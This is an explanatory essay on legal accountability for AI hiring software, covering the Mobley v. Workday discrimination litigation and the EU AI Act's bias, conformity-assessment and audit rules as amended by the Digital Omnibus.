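Under New York City's law, an employer decides whether its software needs an audit and who does it. In a lawsuit, rejected applicants can demand documents, data and testimony from a company, and a judge can order it to comply. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in February 2023, is the first case of its kind to broadly target AI screening software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, which can collect job applications and rate how well they match a vacancy. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. So far the judges have decided only which claims can go ahead, who can join them and what evidence the applicants can see.

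### Derek Mobley's claims

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing very similar work as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on them.

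A hundred rejections look damning, but they are weak evidence on their own. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

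(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. If the chance of an offer were 3%, the probability would rise to about 1 in 20. With so many people applying, some would have such a run of failures even if the software were perfectly fair.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had given it the task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews, as Mobley alleged.

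Not every vendor would qualify. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be.

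Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone. Knowing about a gap is not enough to prove intent. Mobley can ask to restore these claims if Workday's documents show that intent. Until then, his federal case depends entirely on disparate impact.

### What the applicants have to prove

To establish disparate impact, plaintiffs first have to show a significant gap between groups, identify the practice they blame, and show that the practice caused the gap. Causation is especially hard to prove against a vendor, because its customers also make decisions. The invented figures below show how a comparison between customers could help.

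| | Under 40, interviewed | 40 or over, interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers with the AI feature off | 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Employers with it on, scenario 1 | 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Employers with it on, scenario 2 | 20% | 12% | 0.60 |

In scenario 1, the gap is the same with and without the feature, so something else probably causes it. In scenario 2, the feature may be making the gap worse, although the employers that switched it on might differ from the others in ways that also affect the gap.

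If the plaintiffs prove all three points, the defendant can still try to justify the practice. This is easier under age law than under the business-necessity test for race and sex. Under Supreme Court decisions from 2005 and 2008, the defendant has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but it does not need to have chosen the method that harms older people least.

### The age collective

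In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, did not recommend them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. People must opt in to a collective, unlike most class actions, which include members unless they opt out.

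Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, that customers can switch its AI features off, and that applicants' qualifications vary too much for a single case. Lin replied that Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a low rating could count as a denied recommendation. The plaintiffs' qualifications did not matter at this stage, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. An applicant who would have been rejected anyway can ask the court to stop an unfair practice, though perhaps not to award compensation.

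Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". But the threshold for preliminary certification is low. The plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that a common policy had affected them all, and certification mainly allowed them to send notices.

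### What the applicants could and could not obtain

The case has already produced information that outsiders could not have demanded, including written answers from Workday about how Candidate Skills Match works. The table shows what happened to four other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| List of Workday's customers | Workday provided it in October 2025 |
| Data from Workday's own bias tests | The court let Workday withhold it |
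| Customers' records of their applicants | The court refused to make Workday produce them |
| Reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce | The court ordered Workday to produce them |

The last three outcomes come from an order that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, written by Maatman, Brown and Underwood for the law firm Duane Morris, describes the order. Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected Workday's bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by telling the public that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests outside court was not enough.

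Workday can therefore keep saying that it tests its products rigorously to "confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", while the people suing it cannot see the results. The tests may well support the company. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays privileged, and if many do, less evidence will reach the courts. But without that protection, companies would have even less reason to test.

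The applicant records were harder to obtain because Workday and some of its customers each said the other should provide them. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts give customers ownership of the data. A clause allows Workday to release the data under a court order, but Beeler held that this clause did not give Workday the control that would oblige it to produce them. Some customers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

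The workforce reports are relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the reports may show what the company knew about gaps between groups. They include the federal reports that the EEOC voted to stop collecting in December 2026, so future plaintiffs may not have this evidence.

### Time, money and secrecy

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. In January 2026, two days before their request for class certification was due, Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". According to her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), they had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers in the three months since receiving the list, and seemed to have left whole sets of documents unopened for months. She questioned whether they would invest enough in the case. The lawyers disputed the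 criticism and said they were discussing help from the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

Workday has also contested the case at almost every stage. Bussing guesses in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the company wants to delay and to narrow the issues before settling. A settlement could pay applicants and change the software without anyone establishing whether it had discriminated. Even without a settlement, courts often issue protective orders that let the other side's lawyers read confidential documents but not publish them, so the public may learn very little of what a lawsuit reveals.

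Claims Journal reports that surveys suggest more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. There has been little litigation over them, perhaps because applicants often don't know that software assessed them.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that age discrimination law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Bussing considers the argument weak, but Workday had earlier cited two federal appeals courts outside California in support of it, so it remains a real risk for the age collective on appeal. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

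On 22 June Lin allowed further claims to proceed. Several plaintiffs had sued under California's discrimination law, although some of them lived and had applied for jobs elsewhere. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that Lin applied the law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable.

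Lin also restored a disability claim by a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer. She had dismissed it in March because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect those conditions. The new complaint alleged that the tools could pick up proxies such as medical leave. She rejected two additions that the plaintiffs had made without permission, a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

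### Workday's defence and the hearing in March 2027

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, which few could afford.

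Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The three features at issue came from two different companies, learned from different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

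These objections are serious because a collective defined by AI scoring requires some way to tell who was scored, and an age claim requires a comparison by age. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. However, much of the missing evidence is in customer records that the plaintiffs could not get from Workday, so we can infer little from its absence about whether the tools are fair.

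Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles the one in the table above, but it lacks success rates for each age group. Most applications fail at any employer, so a list of failures could not reveal a moderate gap in those rates.

Workday says in its public defence that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits. The hospital score did not use race either, but it still underestimated Black patients' needs. A clue to race, such as a Morehouse degree, does not necessarily hurt an applicant, though. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, some language models favoured Morehouse graduates. Only data on how Workday's own tools rated real applicants can show whether they discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March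 2027.

### The federal retreat and the argument about quotas

The EEOC once backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025, about three weeks before Lin certified the collective, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes, so private plaintiffs were already doing most of the enforcement. The order does not repeal any statute, and neither it nor the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion binds Lin.

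Opponents of disparate-impact liability fear that it leads to quotas, because employers may think it cheaper to hire by race or sex until the numbers match than to defend a gap in court. They can point to New Haven, which discarded the results of a fire-service promotion exam on which white candidates had done best, saying it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated by race against the firefighters who had done well.

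Supporters reply that Title VII does not require employers to balance their workforces and that it bars them from adjusting test scores by race. Quotas are also a poor defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process.

The worry about quotas is most convincing when proving a method valid is expensive and the law is vague about what counts as proof. It is less convincing for software, because a vendor can often compare versions and choose one with a smaller gap without considering any individual applicant's race. Abolishing disparate impact liability would also deny a remedy to many people harmed by software, since a model can produce a large gap that nobody intended.

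### State laws and another route to disclosure

State law gives applicants some protection if federal law weakens. In Illinois, amendments that took effect in January 2026 bar employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

California's regulations, in force since October 2025, address several problems that arose in *Mobley*. They make clear that an agent can include a company that carries out an employer's hiring functions through automated tools, and they require employers to keep data from such tools for four years. They also treat bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. This could lead companies to disclose more tests, because a company that relies on its results in court will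 find it hard to keep them privileged.

Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Applicants still have to prove that discrimination occurred.

These state laws could survive even if Congress changed Title VII. They would be less secure if the Supreme Court ruled that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional, because that reasoning could apply to states too.

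In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, job applicants are trying to get information without proving discrimination. They argue that Eightfold, another hiring-software company, produces reports on applicants that fall under consumer-reporting law, which already covers many background checks. That law entitles people to see what a reporting company holds about them and dispute mistakes, and it requires employers to give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. If the argument succeeds, an applicant could find and correct an error while the job was still open. But one person's report would not show how the software treats a group, so anyone looking for bias would still need to collect reports from many applicants.

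## The EU AI Act: documentation, self-assessment and outside checks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to look for bias and document their work before they sell a tool, whereas a lawsuit like *Mobley* begins only after people believe a tool has harmed them. For most tools, though, the Act lets developers decide for themselves whether they have met the requirements.

The Act came into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's rules on bias and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they reduce discrimination.

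### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, deciding who gets welfare benefits, and many uses in policing and the courts. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Amsterdam was both provider and deployer of its welfare model, Smart Check. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the rules also cover companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

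A provider may decide that its listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, another law firm's copy of the rules. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work, so a vendor of software that scores applicants can hardly use this exception. Under New York City's law, by contrast, an employer can avoid the audit by giving the score less weight.

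Providers that use the exception must document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus kept this duty but removed the public summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and probably excludes simple rules written entirely by people. The discriminatory score used for Dutch student grants might therefore fall outside the Act.

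An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants can become a provider itself, with all the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then help by disclosing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored this statement would be responsible for a model it could not properly examine.

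### A hiring tool before it goes on sale

Suppose a company in Lyon makes software that ranks job applicants and rents it to a Spanish supermarket chain. The company trained the software on records of which past applicants managers had hired.

*Article 10* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the vendor to check its design choices, where its data came from and how it prepared them. The vendor must also state what the data are supposed to measure, which should lead it to ask whether past managers' decisions are a good measure of ability. It must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, including any that arise when the software's output influences its later data, and take steps to prevent them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the software will assess.

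The Act does not specify which measure of bias to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Whether a tool looks fair can depend on the measure chosen, as in the COMPAS dispute.

The vendor records its tests in the technical documentation, including the measures it used to look for discriminatory effects. This documentation goes to authorities on request, but not to the public. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for it. The vendor must also design the software to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight.

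The conformity assessment comes next and establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. According to VDE, a German technical association, vendors of hiring tools carry it out internally, with no outside body involved. The vendor checks its own documentation, quality management and development process. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark that manufacturers use to show compliance with EU rules, and registers the tool. The vendor must repeat the procedure if it later makes a substantial change not planned for in the original assessment.

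| Duty | Who carries it out | Who else can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Examining data for bias | Vendor | Authorities, on request |
| Technical documentation | Vendor | Authorities, on request |
| Conformity assessment | Vendor | The public sees the declaration |
| Registration | Vendor, and the employer if it is a public body | The public |
| Human oversight | Employer, using features the vendor designed | Authorities |
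| Logs | Vendor and employer, for the logs each controls | Authorities, on request |
| Monitoring after sale | Vendor, with information from employers | Authorities, which must be told of serious incidents |

The database entry will contain more information than entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register usually do, because it includes the instructions for use. These must describe the tool's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A vendor might therefore have to publish some evidence of bias, but that wording allows the vendor to publish very little.

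### Duties once the tool is in use

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket's duties. The supermarket must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool and keep the logs for at least six months. That is a short time for someone who suspects discrimination only after a year of rejections, and much less than the four years California requires.

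The vendor must keep collecting and reviewing information about how the tool works in practice. This could matter more than the checks before sale. Amsterdam's tests on old data, for example, did not predict how Smart Check would treat new applicants.

Breaking EU laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", which the vendor must report to the authorities. But the vendor would first have to recognise that its tool had caused illegal discrimination, and a company that avoids looking for it may never find anything to report.

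If a city council rented the same tool to hire its own staff, it would have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, which the supermarket does not have to do. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and how people can complain. They must send the result to the authority that supervises the market, and public bodies must also publish a summary in the EU database. Since the Omnibus, all of these users can reuse parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires.

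### When an outside body has to check

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to check products. The category covers software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them by sensitive traits or infers their emotions. It excludes software that only verifies a person's identity, such as the software used at passport gates.

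Even biometric providers can often avoid an outside check. According to Mishcon's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, a provider may assess itself if it has fully followed an official technical standard. It needs an outside check if it has not, or if no such standard exists. Outside checks will therefore become less common as standards appear.

The provider can normally choose its notified body and pays it, which creates some of the same incentives as in New York City. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor carries out the assessment instead.

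### Using ethnic data to test for ethnic bias

Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity. European data protection law prohibits using such data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex and age, which is one reason European audits examine them more often.

A company could ask applicants for consent, but people who want a job may not feel free to refuse, and few may agree. Suppose 1,500 applicants belong to the majority and 500 to an ethnic minority, and the tool shortlists 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. If one in ten people in each group states their origin, the tester has records for 150 majority and 50 minority applicants. The standard error of the gap is then about 6.8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a 10-point difference. With data on everyone, the standard error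 would be 2.1 points, and a 10-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The original Act addressed this problem in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) is about this provision. Recital 70 of the Act described such use as a matter of substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for an exception in data protection law. The Omnibus moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The supermarket could therefore test the tool on its own applicants, although the article does not require it to. The permission already applies, so companies can start testing before their other duties begin.

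The company may use this data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must limit access, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and record why the data was necessary. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The condition that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data could hinder independent audits. Read literally, it would stop the vendor from giving the records to an outside auditor, though it is unclear whether an auditor working under the vendor's instructions counts as another party. The vendor could instead run the auditor's code itself, as Amsterdam did. Deleting the data early may also make tests hard to repeat.

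Article 4a also does not supply data that a company lacks. Applicants can still decline to state their origin, and estimates like those in the Upstart audit are unreliable for some groups.

### What applicants and authorities can demand

A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person made the final choice. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the right applies only where other EU law, mainly data protection law, does not already give a right to an explanation.

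BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right to explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A job applicant who learned that an employment gap had lowered her rank could correct a mistaken date, but she would still not know how the tool treated women as a group.

Each EU country has public bodies called market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation, its training and test data, and in some cases its source code. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to them. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and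 whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

Equality bodies, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, can also obtain the documentation. If it is not enough to show whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. This could have helped in the Dutch case against Meta. Under the Omnibus, requests for documents go through the market surveillance authority, which adds a step, but the authority must then get any missing documents from the company. Equality bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

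### The delay and the missing standards

The Omnibus changed the start date of the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they changed the dates because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

Many existing tools will be exempt for longer. If the Lyon vendor puts its software on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to release products early and to describe later updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

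The postponement did not cover the right to an explanation, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether an applicant can use the right before then.

A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The choice of bias measures in that standard could therefore settle, for most companies, the question the Act leaves open. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for managing bias, but it is unclear when it will be ready or whether it will set any limit on gaps between groups. Until the standards are approved, the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers companies non-binding advice.

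### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets different rules for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, including discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Every year they must also pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance, and publish the report. If the auditor finds fault, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on each recommendation or why it will not.

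The first audit reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. Auditors found that platforms had failed to meet some of their duties. But some auditors gave no opinion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating, which left out some of the most disputed questions. Critics also objected that auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks, and paid more attention to whether a company had a procedure for assessing risks than to whether it worked. That is a serious weakness for discrimination, because the DSA sets no numerical limit on skewed advertising like the one in Meta's American settlement. A platform could therefore have a well-documented process and still show ads for mechanics' jobs mostly to men.

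The DSA also lets researchers who are independent of commercial interests apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data, so that they can study risks in the EU. The rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right, so an academic who suspects that the Lyon vendor's tool is biased can complain to an authority but cannot demand data.

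The two laws overlap for job advertisements, because Annex III includes AI that targets them. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI built into the largest platforms, starting from the DSA's risk assessments and audits. The AI Office can order access to a system, inspect a company's premises and appoint outside auditors. It has the same powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise one that the Lyon vendor built on the same model.

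### The case for and against self-assessment

The Act's drafters argued that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with risks such as discrimination, so outside assessment should begin with a narrow group of systems. Developers have the best access to their own systems. Outside assessment also costs money, which is hardest on small companies, and there may not be enough assessors. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide for companies, advises those that need a notified body (an outside assessor) to book early, because capacity is limited and everyone faces the same deadline. If the Act required outside assessment for every hiring tool, vendors might wait months for a superficial review.

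A developer that assesses its own system can overlook the assumption that caused the bias. The maker of the hospital risk score could have shown that it predicted costs accurately for Black and white patients, and concluded that it was fair. Developers also benefit from finding nothing wrong. Rotterdam wrote a script to check its welfare model for over-represented groups but never used it. An employer may take the CE mark to mean that an independent body has approved the tool, when the vendor applied the mark without an outside check.

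The shortage of assessors is a good reason to introduce outside checks gradually, but it does little to justify leaving them out permanently, since few firms will train assessors for work that no law requires. New York City's experience suggests that compulsory audits achieve little if the client chooses the auditor and the auditor can choose the data. Market surveillance authorities could avoid both problems by selecting some hiring tools each year and testing them on real applicants' records. The Act lets them demand the documents and data they would need for this. They would also need staff who can do the tests, and some countries were late even in setting up the authorities.
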